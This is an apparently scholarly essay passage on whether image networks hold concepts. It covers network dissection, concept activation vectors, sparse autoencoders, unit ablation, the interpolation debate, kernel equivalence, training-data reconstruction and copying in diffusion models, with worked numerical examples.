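A search for a high "bird" score uses the whole network, so the resulting picture doesn't show whether any one part stands for birds. Researchers have looked for such parts by recording the activity inside networks as they process photographs. Freiesleben sets two conditions for saying that a part represents a concept. The part must be active when the network receives examples of the concept, and removing or altering the part must remove or change the concept's role in the network's predictions. Most methods test only the first condition.

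### Matching units to labelled regions

Network dissection compares where a unit is active with where people see things. A unit here means a whole feature map, not a single neuron. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, proceed as follows:

1. Collect pictures in which people have marked and named objects, parts, materials, textures and colours.
2. Run the pictures through the network and record each unit's activity at every position.
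3. Mark the positions where the unit's activity is in its top 0.5% across all the pictures.
4. For each name, divide the area that the unit's marks share with the named regions by the total area that either covers. The unit gets the name with the highest result, as long as that exceeds 0.04.

If a unit's marks cover 100 points of a picture, a bird covers 60, and 40 points belong to both, they cover 120 in total, so the overlap score is 40/120, or 0.33.

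Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, applied a version of this to a classifier that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene, such as "kitchen" and "ski resort". Its training labels named no objects, but the 512 units in its last convolutional layer matched 51 kinds of object, 22 parts, 12 materials and 8 colours. Unit 150 matched aeroplanes, with an overlap of 0.09. The team then tested this unit on images from ImageNet, which the network had not been trained on. When they classified every image that activated the unit above a fixed level as an aeroplane, the accuracy was 85.6%, with aeroplanes and everything else weighted equally.

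Freiesleben finds the overlaps unimpressive, since even the best examples in the 2017 study reach only about 0.3 and the pass mark is 0.04. The scores are low partly because of how they are measured. The 2020 version marks the top 1% of positions, so if aeroplanes filled 0.2% of the image area, a perfect aeroplane detector would score at most 0.2. That version also took its named regions from another network, whose overlap with human markings averages only 0.23 for objects. A low overlap is therefore weaker evidence against a unit than it seems.

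The units' poor selectivity is a more serious problem. In *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020) examined a unit in AlexNet that seemed to detect Monarch butterflies. Of the 60 photographs that activated it most strongly, 59 showed Monarchs. But the collection contained 1,241 photographs of Monarchs, so a threshold that selected only those 60 photographs missed 95% of them, and 72 did not activate the unit at all. At the threshold that best balanced misses against false alarms, over 99% of the photographs selected showed something else.

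The 99% sounds worse than it is, because only about one photograph in 580 showed a Monarch. The aeroplane unit would do no better on this measure. Aeroplanes make up two of ImageNet's 1,000 categories, so if the unit is wrong 14.4% of the time about both aeroplanes and everything else, roughly 99% of the photographs it picks out will belong to other categories. A photograph that activates the unit is about six times as likely as an average one to show an aeroplane. That is useful to a network that combines many such clues, but the unit can't identify aeroplanes by itself.

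Gale and colleagues also ran AlexNet's units in reverse, using a trained generator as the image prior, and asked people whether the 100 pictures made for each unit had an object in common. At least 80% of viewers said yes for 59% of the output units, but for fewer than 5% of the units in two hidden layers. Training ties each output unit to a category, so recognisable pictures from the output units don't guarantee that earlier layers contain units for recognisable things.

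Looking at single units may be the wrong way to find concepts. Bau and colleagues tested this in 2017 by applying a random rotation to the 256 units of AlexNet's last convolutional layer, which makes each new unit a weighted sum of all the old ones. The number of different concepts that matched a unit fell by 80%, so the match between the original units and nameable things is not an accident. But the following layers can undo the rotation exactly, so the rotated network gives the same answers as the original. A network can therefore classify just as well with its information about birds spread over hundreds of units, and Freiesleben accepts that networks may store human concepts this way.

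### Finding a direction

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, look for directions that represent concepts, instead of individual units. The activity of a layer with 512 units is a point in a space with 512 dimensions. To find the direction for "striped", a researcher runs striped pictures and random pictures through the network and fits a flat boundary between the two groups of points. The concept activation vector is the direction at right angles to this boundary, pointing towards the striped side.

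The next step is to test whether a small move in that direction raises a category's score. Suppose a layer has two units and the "striped" direction is (0.8, 0.6). For one photograph, the "zebra" score rises at a rate of 3 as the first unit's activity increases, and falls at a rate of 1 as the second unit's activity increases. Moving along the direction then changes the score at a rate of 0.8 × 3 − 0.6 × 1 = 1.8, so making the activity more "striped" raises the "zebra" score. Kim and colleagues report the share of zebra photographs for which this rate is positive. Even a random set of pictures yields a direction, so they repeat the procedure, typically 500 times with different random pictures, and discard results that don't differ reliably from 50%.

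Kim and colleagues used only 30 pictures of each concept and found that "arms" mattered more to the "dumbbell" score than the other concepts they tried. This supports what Mordvintsev and colleagues inferred from their inverted pictures, but the method measures only the effect of a small change in the network's activity, not what happens when the arm is missing.

They also tested concept activation vectors in a case where they could check the answer. They trained four networks on photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with captions written on them, and varied how often the captions were wrong. They then removed the captions to measure how much each network depended on them. For cabs, the networks relied more on the image than the caption, and the concept activation vectors gave the same result. People shown heat maps of the pixels that mattered most identified the more important cue 52%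 of the time, about as often as they would by guessing.

A boundary can also separate pictures for the wrong reason. Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, showed this with a ResNet-50 and 148 kinds of object. For "horse", they fitted a boundary using 50 pictures with horses and 50 without. They then collected pictures without horses that the boundary had put on the horse side, and fitted a second boundary to pick out pictures like those, using no examples that contained a horse. Across the 148 objects, the second boundaries still detected the real object with an accuracy of 74%, compared with 81% for the ordinary boundaries and 50% for guessing. The directions of the two boundaries for the same object had an average cosine similarity of 0.62, higher than the 0.44 between "sink" and "toilet".

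Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues conclude that much of a typical boundary's accuracy comes from things that appear alongside the object. Their experiment probably overstates this, because the second boundary was trained on the first one's mistakes, which made some resemblance between the two inevitable. Also, a cow mistaken for a horse has similar legs and a similar coat, as well as a similar field around it. Even so, their result means that an accuracy of 81% can't establish that a direction stands for horses.

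### Splitting activity into features

Dissection and concept activation vectors require a researcher to decide in advance which concepts to look for, but sparse autoencoders do not. They are based on the superposition hypothesis, which is that a network stores more features than it has units by giving each feature its own direction and letting the directions overlap slightly. A space with n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles to each other, but for exponentially many that are nearly at right angles. Each unit then contributes to several features, which would explain why some units respond to unrelated things such as cats and cars.

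A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that researchers train on the activity of one layer. It converts the activity, a, into a much longer list of numbers, f, and then rebuilds the activity from that list:

f = ReLU(Wa + b)

â = Df

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and each column of D is the direction of one feature, with its length fixed at 1. Training adjusts W, b and D to minimise

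‖a − â‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

where the first term penalises errors in rebuilding the activity and the second penalises the use of many features. For any one picture, most of the numbers in f end up at zero.

Suppose a layer has two units and three features, with birds in the direction (1, 0), cats in the direction (−0.5, 0.87) and cars in the direction (−0.5, −0.87). The first unit is negative for both cats and cars, so it can't separate them by itself. Activity of (2, 0) fits either a bird of strength 2 or a bird of strength 3 with a cat and a car of strength 1 each, because the cat and the car together add (−1, 0). The penalty, λ times the total strength, is 2λ for the bird alone and 5λ for all three features, so training favours the bird alone.

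The penalty favors short descriptions, which may not be the ones people would give. A feature that is active for birds could be responding to thin branches against the sky. The features also depend on the length of the list, since a longer one can split "bird" into heads, wings and birds in flight. Someone has to look at the pictures that activate a feature to name it, and then change the feature to find out whether the network uses it.

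### Switching parts off and on

A part's correlation with an object can't show whether the network uses that part. Suppose that two units, u and v, both have an activity of 1 when an aeroplane is in view and 0 otherwise, and that the network computes its "airfield" score as 2u + 0v. Recording the units' activity can't distinguish them. But when an aeroplane is in view, setting u to 0 lowers the score by 2, while setting v to 0 doesn't change it.

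Bau and colleagues (2020) set units in the scene classifier's last convolutional layer to zero, without retraining the network. They ranked the units by how much removing each one lowered the network's accuracy on a category in the training pictures, then measured the effect on pictures the network had not seen. The table gives the results for "ski resort".

| Units left working | Telling ski resorts from other scenes (guessing: 50%) | Naming the scene out of 365 (guessing: 0.27%) |
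|---|---|---|
| All 512 | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| All but the 4 most important | 64.0% | not reported |
| All but the 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| Only the 20 most important | 77.7% | 2.1% |

The four most important units for recognizing ski resorts matched snow, mountains, houses and trees. Without its 20 most important ski-resort units, the network still named scenes in general almost as well as before. Across categories, removing the 20 most important units for a category reduced accuracy on that category to 53.0% on average, while removing the other 492 reduced it by only 3.6%.

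The same units help explain some of the network's mistakes. When an adversarial change to a picture of a ski resort made the network label it a bedroom, the units for snow, mountains, houses and trees responded less strongly, and the units for beds, heads and sofas responded more strongly in places where the picture showed none of those things.

Freiesleben has argued that removing units has little effect, citing an earlier study in which accuracy for a category fell by about 8% on average. The 2020 results are much stronger, but they don't fully meet his second condition, because the team chose the 20 units for their importance to ski resorts, not for their match with snow. A direct test would remove every unit that matches snow and check that accuracy falls for all the snowy categories but not for the others.

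Removing one unit at a time can also miss a role that several units share. If the "airfield" score depends on whichever of two aeroplane units is more active, removing either one alone has no effect. Freiesleben notes that 37 units in one network match aeroplanes. He predicts, but does not show, that removing all of them would make little difference to how well the network detects aeroplanes.

Interventions on generators come closer to his condition, because researchers can choose the units by what they match and see the result in the picture. In *GAN Dissection*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2018) studied generative adversarial networks (GANs), which learn to make pictures by competing with a second network that tries to tell the pictures from photographs. The team measured the average causal effect of a set of units on objects such as doors. For doors, this is the average amount of door in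 the picture with the units forced on, minus the average amount with them forced off.

In the 2020 study, switching off the 20 units that best matched trees in a generator of outdoor church scenes removed 53.3% of the tree pixels across 10,000 pictures. The buildings stayed, and walls and windows appeared where trees had hidden them. Switching on 20 door units added a door to a wall, in a size and style that suited the building. Switching on the same units in the sky or on a tree had almost no effect. The door units therefore don't store a fixed picture of a door, and later layers combine their activity with information about the surroundings.

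Some objects were harder to remove. In a generator of conference rooms, switching off 20 units erased most of the people, curtains or windows, but tables and chairs only became smaller or sparser. Bau and colleagues suggest that chairs resist removal because they are part of what makes a room a conference room. There may also be more units for them. The effects depend on which units are switched off, rather than coming from general damage. Switching off 20 random units left the FID, a measure of picture quality, at 43.2, while switching off 20 that people had linked to visible flaws improved it to 27.1.

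These generators learned by making pictures, so the tree and door units are not evidence about what a classifier learns from labels. Freiesleben expects generators to represent concepts better, because making a picture requires a richer set of concepts than classifying one. A classifier can ignore the wall behind the tree whenever the wall doesn't help identify the scene.

### Who decides what a unit means?

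An intervention can show that the network uses a part without showing what the part represents. In *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks*, Räz (2023) argues that calling a unit "aeroplane" depends on human interpretation. Where people see an aeroplane, the network may detect only a shiny tube with horizontal bars. Both descriptions fit the same regions of the photographs, and removing the unit would make the network worse at recognising hangars either way. Räz connects this with W. V. O. Quine's argument that the same evidence can fit several accounts of what a word refers to. He adds that dissection picks the best name from a fixed list, which may not include the right one.

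Both problems arose in the 2018 study. People named one unit "sofa" after seeing the 20 pictures that activated it most, but the automatic method, which used 1,000 pictures, named it "ceiling". Another unit responded to white bands at the top and bottom of the picture, which the list had no name for. Such cases were fairly rare, and raters accepted 149 of the 154 automatic names checked. But this agreement doesn't answer Räz's objection, because people who see an aeroplane will accept the name "aeroplane" even if the network responds only to the tube shape.

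Räz is only partly sceptical. He treats having a concept as a set of abilities, including some grasp of how the concept relates to others, and thinks networks learn relations such as the one between aeroplanes and hangars. To make the naming more reliable, he recommends combining several methods and building synthetic pictures in which the designers have labelled the intermediate concepts. The synthetic pictures look more promising because a designer can include aeroplanes that aren't shiny tubes. If dissection and concept activation vectors both use photographs in which nearly all aeroplanes are shiny tubes, they could easily agree on the wrong name.

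López-Rubio, in *Throwing light on black boxes*, draws a more favourable conclusion from the same experiments. Researchers give a scene classifier no information about beds or tables, yet the same network design develops units for tables when trained on kitchens, for beds when trained on bedrooms, and for trees when trained on parks. He concludes that many visual categories are present in the images rather than being arbitrary human inventions, and that a system can learn them without language. He acknowledges that people judge which units count as meaningful, that several units usually share a category, and that a category includes an object's usual surroundings.

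Training keeps producing units that match things like beds and trees, even without labels for them, so representing such things must be a useful intermediate step in sorting or making pictures of scenes. The experiments are weaker evidence that the images contain human categories in particular, because the search began with a list of human categories. A unit that matched an equally natural category with no name would have counted as uninterpretable.

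López-Rubio also defines a unit's category very permissively, as the set of images that activate the unit above a threshold. By this definition, the unit can never misclassify an image. He explicitly sets aside whether these categories meet objective standards of correctness, which more demanding accounts of concepts require. A sceptic could therefore accept nearly everything he claims about visual categories and still deny that the network has the concept of a bird.

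### Telling a kind from its cues

Li and Zhang (2023), in *Does a Neural Network Really Encode Symbolic Concepts?*, expect a learned concept to be one of a few that explain each answer, to recur across examples and networks, and to push consistently towards a category. They apply these tests to combinations of input features, such as a motorbike's light, front wheel and middle frame, and find that trained networks usually pass. But a reliable cluster of cues would pass too, so consistency alone can't show whether a network represents a kind of thing or only a cluster of cues.

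Räz's example suggests a stricter test, using aeroplanes that lack the usual visual cues and other objects that have them. An "aeroplane" part should respond to a wooden biplane, a matt green transport plane and a jet seen from the front, but not to a polished pipe with shelves attached. The test has to change most of the cues together, because a part that detects a cluster of cues can still work when any one of them is missing. The aeroplane unit's success on ImageNet rules out dependence on one particular collection of photographs, but most aeroplanes in both collections look alike.

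Applying Feather and colleagues' metamer test to the part alone could reveal the opposite error, in which the part also responds to many things outside the kind it is supposed to stand for.

The interventions would also need to cover a wider range of tasks. In a scene classifier, an aeroplane matters only as a clue to an airfield or a hangar, and a shiny tube is nearly as good a clue, so the task doesn't reward the network for telling them apart. A network that also counts objects, answers questions and predicts what will happen next gives a better test. If its "bird" part stands for birds, switching that part off should disturb all its answers about birds, including whether a bird will fly away, and leave its answers about kites unchanged.

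A part that stands for birds should also respond to evidence that isn't visual. If the network is given a caption identifying the duck on the pond as a wooden decoy, the "bird" part should become less active, or later layers should stop using its output, even though every pixel is the same.

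## Is the network only interpolating between its training pictures?

A sceptic can accept that a network has units for beaks and wings and still say that it only interpolates between its training pictures. To interpolate is to produce outputs that lie between known examples, and people who say this about neural networks mean at least three different things by it:

- Every picture is an average of training pictures, pixel by pixel.
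- Every picture lies between training pictures in a space that the network has learned, where the point halfway between a wren and a heron is another bird, not a double exposure.
- The network stores its training examples, and each output is a weighted combination of them.

Evidence against one of these claims is often no evidence against the others.

### Averages of pixels

A colour image of 224×224 pixels is a list of 150,528 numbers, so we can treat it as a point in a space with 150,528 dimensions. A blend of several images is a weighted average in which no weight is negative and the weights add up to 1. The convex hull of a training set is the set of all possible blends of its images. In two dimensions, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around the points.

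Suppose images have two pixels and the training images are (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1). The image (0.5, 0.25) is in the hull, because it is a blend of 25% (0, 0), 50% (1, 0) and 25% (0, 1). The image (0.8, 0.8) is outside the hull, because it would take 80% of (1, 0) and 80% of (0, 1), which add up to more than 100%.

In *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021) define interpolation as falling inside the hull and extrapolation as falling outside it. They argue that with more than about 100 dimensions, new data almost never fall inside. One reason is that when an image has many pixels, at least one is likely to be outside the range seen in training. Given 99 random training images, a new image's first pixel has a 98% chance of lying between the darkest and brightest values already seen. If the pixels vary independently, the chance that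 all of them do is 13% for 100 pixels and about two in a billion for 1,000. Even an image with every pixel in range can be outside the hull, as (0.8, 0.8) is.

The argument relies on a theorem that Imre Bárány and Zoltán Füredi proved in 1988. Suppose N random points are spread evenly through a ball with d dimensions. As d grows, the probability that a new random point lies in their convex hull tends to 1 if N is greater than 2^(d/2)/d, and to 0 if N is smaller.

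| Dimensions | Points needed, 2^(d/2)/d |
|---|---|
| 10 | 3 |
| 30 | 1,092 |
| 50 | 671,089 |
| 52 | 1,290,555 |
| 100 | 11 trillion |

ImageNet's 1.28 million training photographs pass the threshold for 51 dimensions but not for 52. The threshold for 150,528 dimensions is a number with more than 22,000 digits. The figure of 52 is only illustrative, because the theorem describes what happens as the number of dimensions grows without limit, and photographs are not spread evenly through a ball. Balestriero and colleagues therefore also tested real images, using small central patches or shrunken copies to vary the number of dimensions. The share of test images inside the hull fell exponentially as the number of dimensions increased, and was negligible well before the images reached full size.

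Test photographs are very unlikely to be blends of training photographs, and classifiers still label most of them correctly, so classifiers can't depend on test photographs being blends. Pictures made by inversion are also very unlikely to be blends. With a score like 2a − b, from the earlier two-pixel example, a blend can never score higher than the best picture in it, so a picture that scores higher than every training picture can't be a blend of them. This proof doesn't cover deep networks, whose scores are not simple sums of pixels, but pictures have so many dimensions that a blend is improbable for deep networks too.

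Lying outside the hull is a very weak kind of novelty, though. With so many dimensions, nearly every training photograph is a corner of the hull. Exaggerating such a photograph's differences from the average photograph by a thousandth produces a picture that lies outside the hull, but nobody could tell it from the original. A network that only made near-copies like this would count as extrapolating. The theorem refutes the claim that networks average pixels, but few sceptics would defend that claim, and the networks' pictures could still be derivative in some other way.

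### Paths through a learned space

François Chollet, who created the Keras software library, holds that networks interpolate in a learned space. His textbook *Deep Learning with Python, Third Edition* (Watson and Chollet, 2025) warns in its chapter *Fundamentals of ML* that the most readers can hope for from such a model is "crude interpolation between its training samples".

The chapter distinguishes this kind of interpolation from averaging pixels. The average of two handwritten digits is usually not a digit, but a series of small changes can turn one digit into another while every picture along the way still looks like handwriting. These pictures lie on a manifold, a smooth surface with far fewer dimensions than the space around it. Chollet thinks natural images also lie close to such a manifold, and that training fits the network to an approximation of it. The network then handles a new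 picture, he thinks, by relating it to training pictures nearby on the manifold.

Suppose that all valid two-pixel images lie on a circle of radius 1, and that the training images are (1, 0) and (0, 1). Their average, (0.5, 0.5), is not on the circle. The point halfway along the arc between them, (0.71, 0.71), is a valid image but not a blend of the two. Balestriero and colleagues would call it extrapolation, and Chollet would call it interpolation. Balestriero and colleagues ran a similar test with data along a single curve that bent through many dimensions. New points on the curve still fell outside the hull of the training data, because whether they fall inside depends on the number of dimensions in the smallest flat space that contains the curve.

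Blending also fails to account for new images in a network's embedding space. Balestriero and colleagues took random subsets of the 512 numbers in the embeddings of a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet. With 10 numbers, 90% of the ImageNet test images were inside the hull of the training images. This fell to 26% with 20 numbers and 1% with 30. An untrained network gave almost the same results (91%, 30% and 3%), so training had not made new images into blends of old ones. *Over-parameterization* (2022) also reports that classifying images requires significant extrapolation in a learned space with 64 dimensions. These results count against mixing along straight lines in an embedding, but they don't rule out the curved paths that Chollet's account allows.

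Chollet's claim is hard to refute unless it includes a limit on distance. If any two pictures of birds are connected by a smooth series of pictures of birds, then every possible picture of a bird lies on a path between training examples. The limit given in the textbook is that interpolation only helps with things very close to the training examples. Researchers can test this by moving the test pictures further from the training pictures, as they did in the experiments with repainted and shuffled photographs. The drop in performance ranged from severe for a basic ResNet-50 to slight for CLIP.

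Interpolation of this kind also requires considerable knowledge. To find the birds between a wren and a heron, a network has to represent how birds vary and keep to variations that leave the animal a bird. That is close to what Kant expected of a schema. Watson and Chollet say that human intuition and pattern recognition are largely interpolative too, and that people go further through abstraction, reasoning and common sense. Their claim is therefore an objection to a network's having a concept only on accounts that require inference, not on prototype or exemplar accounts.

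Interpolation also describes recognition better than inversion. Without an image prior, a search through a standard classifier usually ends in something like noise, in a region with no training pictures to interpolate between.

A more general version of the claim is that deep learning cannot go beyond its data at all. Budd and Scarfe (2026) argue similarly in *Why Greatness Cannot Be Interpolated* that current AI systems match patterns well within their training data but lack the creative power to go further. Later in 2026, however, AI systems solved open mathematical problems. Their success refutes the general claim, but it doesn't show that an image classifier goes beyond its training photographs, because those systems are not inverted image classifiers.

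### Weighted sums of stored examples

Domingos (2020), in *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine*, gives the best-known argument that networks work from stored examples. A kernel machine is an older kind of learning program that keeps training examples and compares each new input with them. Its output is

y = Σ aᵢ K(x, xᵢ) + b

where x is the new picture, xᵢ is a training picture and b is a constant. The kernel K measures how similar two pictures are, and aᵢ is the weight of each training picture, which can be negative.

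The two-pixel network shows how a trained network can amount to the same thing. Its score is w₁a + w₂b. Suppose both weights start at 0. With a score this simple, each training step adds a multiple of a training picture to the weights. The multiple is positive if that picture's score should be higher and negative if it should be lower. Suppose that, in total, training adds a picture of a bird, (2, 1), once and subtracts a picture of something else, (0, 2), once. The weights are then (2, −1), which gives the familiar score 2a − b. This score equals the new picture's similarity to the bird, 2a + b, minus its similarity to the other picture, 2b. Every score would still be a weighted sum of comparisons with the two training pictures even if they were deleted.

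In a deep network, the effect of a training step is more complicated. For a given picture, we can list how fast the score would change as each weight increases. This list is the gradient ∇y(x), taken over the weights instead of the pixels. A training step on picture xᵢ moves the weights along ∇y(xᵢ), so its effect on the score of another picture x depends on the product of the two gradients. Domingos adds up these products over the whole of training to get what he calls the path kernel:

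K(x, xᵢ) = ∫ ∇y(x) · ∇y(xᵢ) dt

Two pictures are similar by this measure if training on one would also have changed the score of the other, even if they look quite different pixel by pixel. Domingos proved that, as the training steps become infinitely small, the network's output equals its output before training plus a weighted sum of path kernels, one for each training picture. He concludes that a network's weights are in effect "a superposition of the training examples", and doubts that deep learning discovers new representations. In his view, training only selects from features that the network's design already fixes.

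Domingos's formula is less like an ordinary kernel machine than it looks, because its weights aᵢ depend on the new picture, as he acknowledges in a remark after the proof. An ordinary kernel machine's weights are fixed once training ends. Courtois, Morel and Arias (2022), in *Can neural networks extrapolate?*, find this dependence difficult to interpret. They suggest a more modest reading, in which the change in the network at each moment of training has the form of a kernel machine. Bell, Geyer and colleagues (2023), in *An Exact Kernel Equivalence for Finite Classification Models*, add that the formula describes a sum of many kernel machines, with no single kernel that anyone could analyse. They also found that training steps of a realistic size depart far enough from Domingos's idealised path to cause significant errors.

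Several researchers have since repaired parts of the argument. Bell and colleagues derived an exact version for classifiers, though its measure of similarity has to treat training pictures differently from all others. *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization* (Guo, He and Morel, 2026) extends the theorem to the training methods that engineers use, but its proof requires smooth networks, which excludes those with the common ReLU function. *Second-Order Path Kernel Interpolation Formulas in Machine Learning* (2026) adds a correction for curvature, which the original formula leaves out. The basic idea, that training examples affect new outputs through a kind of similarity, has held up fairly well.

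Domingos's conclusion about representations has held up less well. The path kernel depends on the route the weights took during training, and therefore on the training data. Guo and colleagues point out that the best networks substantially outperform kernel machines whose kernel stays fixed, and in their experiments the kernel increasingly grouped inputs by category during training. A network that has learned to treat a penguin as similar to a robin, and a toy kite as different from both, has learned something about birds even if it then works by comparison. *Iteratively reweighted kernel machines efficiently learn sparse functions* (2025) argues that kernel machines can learn features too if they are retrained repeatedly, so even an exact equivalence would not show that networks have no learned representations.

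The theorem is also too general to show whether a network has a concept. It applies to every smooth model that learns by gradient descent, whatever the task and however well the model does it. It would apply even to a network that passed every test for having the concept BIRD. Courtois and colleagues found large differences between networks that the theorem covers. Their networks learned the underlying rule on simple tasks and applied it correctly far outside the training examples, but on a harder task, recovering a shape from its boundary, they failed on examples very different from those in training.

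Even if the theorem were exact, a network could store examples and still have a concept according to exemplar theories, which hold that people also rely on stored examples. The resemblance is only partial, because exemplar theories usually involve a small number of separate memories, whereas Domingos's sum includes all the training pictures and merges them into one set of weights.

### Recovering training pictures from a classifier

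If the weights are a superposition of training examples, it might be possible to separate the examples again. Haim, Yehudai and colleagues (2022), in *Reconstructing Training Data from Trained Neural Networks*, did this for small classifiers with two categories. They relied on an earlier theorem about networks of a certain type. If training continues for long enough, the weights w approach a direction in which

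w = Σ λᵢ yᵢ ∇f(xᵢ)

Here f is the network's output, ∇f(xᵢ) is its gradient over the weights for training picture xᵢ, and yᵢ is +1 for one category and −1 for the other. The number λᵢ is positive only for pictures on the margin, the ones closest to the boundary between the categories, and zero for the rest. Haim and colleagues started with random noise and used gradient steps to find a set of pictures and λ values that made the equation hold. This is also inversion, but it targets the complete set of weights instead of the score for a category.

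One network was trained on 500 small photographs to tell animals from vehicles, and another on 500 handwritten digits to tell odd from even. A reconstruction method recovered dozens of training images from each network, slightly noisy but clearly the same pictures. The photographs were labelled only "animal" or "vehicle", yet the network's weights held enough information to reproduce particular animals.

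Training pictures were unusually easy to recover from these networks. Each network had enough weights to store its 500 pictures more than once, and perhaps several times, and Haim and colleagues trained them for a million rounds. By contrast, ResNet-50, an ImageNet classifier, has about 26 million weights, or roughly 100 megabytes, which comes to 80 bytes for each of its 1.28 million training pictures. It can't have stored most of them in any detail, though it could have stored a few. In Haim and colleagues' experiments, recovery became harder as the training set grew. *Deconstructing Data Reconstruction* (2023) extended the method to more than two categories, but still with pictures of at most 32×32 pixels.

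Haim and colleagues also needed the training set to identify their successes. They made 100 runs, each producing 1,000 candidate pictures, and selected those most similar to a real training picture. Many other candidates were noise. Refael, Smorodinsky and colleagues proved in *No Prior, No Leakage* (2025) that this is a basic limitation of the method. Unless the attacker knows something about the data in advance, many other sets of pictures satisfy the equation equally well. Under certain conditions there are infinitely many such sets, some arbitrarily far from the real one. The two-pixel network is ambiguous in the same way, since its weights (2, −1) could come from adding (2, 1) and subtracting (0, 2), or from adding (3, 0) and subtracting (1, 1).

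In one of the alternative sets that Refael and colleagues describe, a single blend replaces two training pictures of the same category. So even if a recovered picture looks like a blend, the network may not have stored it as one. Haim and colleagues found that longer training improved the recovered pictures, while Refael and colleagues found that it made recovery harder. Refael's team deliberately gave the search less prior knowledge, which may explain part of the difference.

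Haim and colleagues also inverted the same classifiers in the ordinary way, by searching for the pictures that produced the highest and lowest outputs. This gave noisy or blurry representatives of each category, not training pictures. Even when a classifier's weights contain particular photographs, searching for a high score doesn't normally retrieve them.

### When diffusion models copy

People who say that AI blends its training data are usually thinking of purpose-built image generators, for which the evidence is more direct. A diffusion model learns to estimate the clean image behind a noisy one. With a finite training set, the estimate with the lowest average error is an average of the training images, each weighted by how likely it is to have produced the noisy image.

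Suppose the training set is two one-pixel images, with brightness −1 and +1, and the noisy image has a brightness of 0.2. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1, the two images get weights of 40% and 60%, and the best estimate is 0.2. If the standard deviation is 0.3, the weights are 1% and 99%, and the best estimate is 0.98. Generation gradually removes noise, so the estimate begins as a blend and ends as one of the training images. A model that did its training task perfectly would combine training images at every step, and all its final pictures would be copies of them.

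Marion and Wu (2026), in *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization*, stress that diffusion models differ greatly from classifiers in this respect. A classifier can label every training picture correctly and still do well on new ones, but a diffusion model that fits its training pictures perfectly can't produce anything new. Several teams reported in 2023 that diffusion models sometimes reproduce training pictures, but most of their output is new, so something must keep them from fitting the training pictures perfectly.

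Whether a network reproduces its training pictures depends partly on how many it was trained on. In *Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations* (2023), Kadkhodaie, Simoncelli and colleagues trained pairs of networks on photographs of faces, with no photograph shared between the two. They then had both networks generate a face from the same noise. With up to 100 photographs each, the networks reproduced their own training pictures, so the two results showed different people. With 1,000, each network produced a distorted version of a training picture. With 100,000, the two networks produced nearly identical faces, which did not resemble the training pictures of either.

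This result is hard to reconcile with the idea that each generated face is a blend of a few particular photographs, because the two networks had no training photographs in common. The two sets shared the regularities of faces, or at least of faces in that collection. A sceptic can fairly reply that such regularities are what "only statistics" means, but these statistics are about faces in general, and the networks no longer depend on which examples they saw.

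Training time is another factor. In an experiment from *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025), two networks trained on separate sets of 2,048 faces also generated nearly identical images at first, and began to copy their own training sets only later in training. Marion and Wu report that two teams independently found that the training time before copying begins is proportional to the number of training images. With a very large collection, engineers stop training long before copying would begin. Marion and Wu consider this enough to explain why large diffusion models mostly don't copy, and say that the harder question is what the models learn before then.

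Their own experiments, with between 2,048 and 16,384 thumbnail photographs, showed that larger networks start copying sooner. They also found that FID, the standard measure of picture quality, is nearly the same whether the generated pictures are compared with the training photographs or with new ones, even when the network has begun to copy. A good FID is therefore not evidence that the pictures are original. Copying may also be partly separable from the rest of what a network has learned. *Provable Separations between Memorization and Generalization in Diffusion Models* (2025) reports that pruning, which removes some of a network's weights, reduced copying without lowering picture quality.

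### Mosaics of patches

*An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models* (Kamb and Ganguli, 2024) explains where the new pictures come from in one class of networks. A convolutional network computes each pixel of its estimate from a patch of the image around that pixel, and it applies the same operations at every position. Kamb and Ganguli worked out the best estimate a network can make under these two limits. This estimate is again a weighted average of training data, but of patches instead of whole pictures.

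As the noise falls, the weight at each pixel concentrates on a single training patch, just as it concentrated on a single image in the one-pixel example. But distant parts of the picture can settle on patches from different photographs, and a patch can end up in a different position than in the original. The result is a mosaic in which each pixel matches the centre of a training patch and neighbouring patches roughly agree.

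The paper's simplest example has two training images, one all black and one all white. A perfect diffusion model could reproduce only those two. A network limited to 3×3 patches can produce any image in which every pixel has the majority colour of the patch around it. For example, it can produce an image that is black on the left and white on the right, but not a single white pixel on a black background, because the other eight pixels in that pixel's patch are black. The number of images the network can produce grows exponentially with image size.

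Kamb and Ganguli then compared the theory with trained networks on four collections of small images, giving both the same starting noise. The calculation uses only the training pictures and the patch size, which changes over time and was measured in the trained networks. The predicted pictures typically matched the networks' pictures with an r² of about 0.9 or higher, where 1 would be perfect. The theory also predicted mistakes, such as the three-legged trousers that networks trained on pictures of clothes sometimes produced. Late in the process the patches are less than about five pixels wide, so nothing in one part of the picture can depend on how many legs there are elsewhere.

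People who say these networks blend their training pictures are nearly right. If a formula that rearranges training patches reproduces almost the whole picture, there is no need to credit the network with a concept of trousers, and a network without that concept could be expected to produce the third leg. The theory may also help explain the identical faces, since two sets of 100,000 portraits presumably contain much the same small patches even if they share no photograph. Kadkhodaie and colleagues propose instead that the networks rebuild an image from wave-like patterns that follow its outlines. *On the Anisotropy of Score-Based Generative Models* (2025) found support for this in convolutional networks, but not in diffusion models built as transformers.

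The patch theory is less accurate for more modern diffusion models that include attention, which lets distant parts of the picture affect each other directly. For one such network, the r² fell to 0.77, still well above the 0.48 for a theory in which the network copies whole images. In many cases the network seemed to turn the predicted mosaic into a coherent object, for example by separating it from the background. Kamb and Ganguli have no full theory of how attention does this, and they compared only thumbnails. Current image generators are much larger and nearly all use attention, so we can't conclude from the theory that they make mosaics too.

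### Applying these results to inverted classifiers

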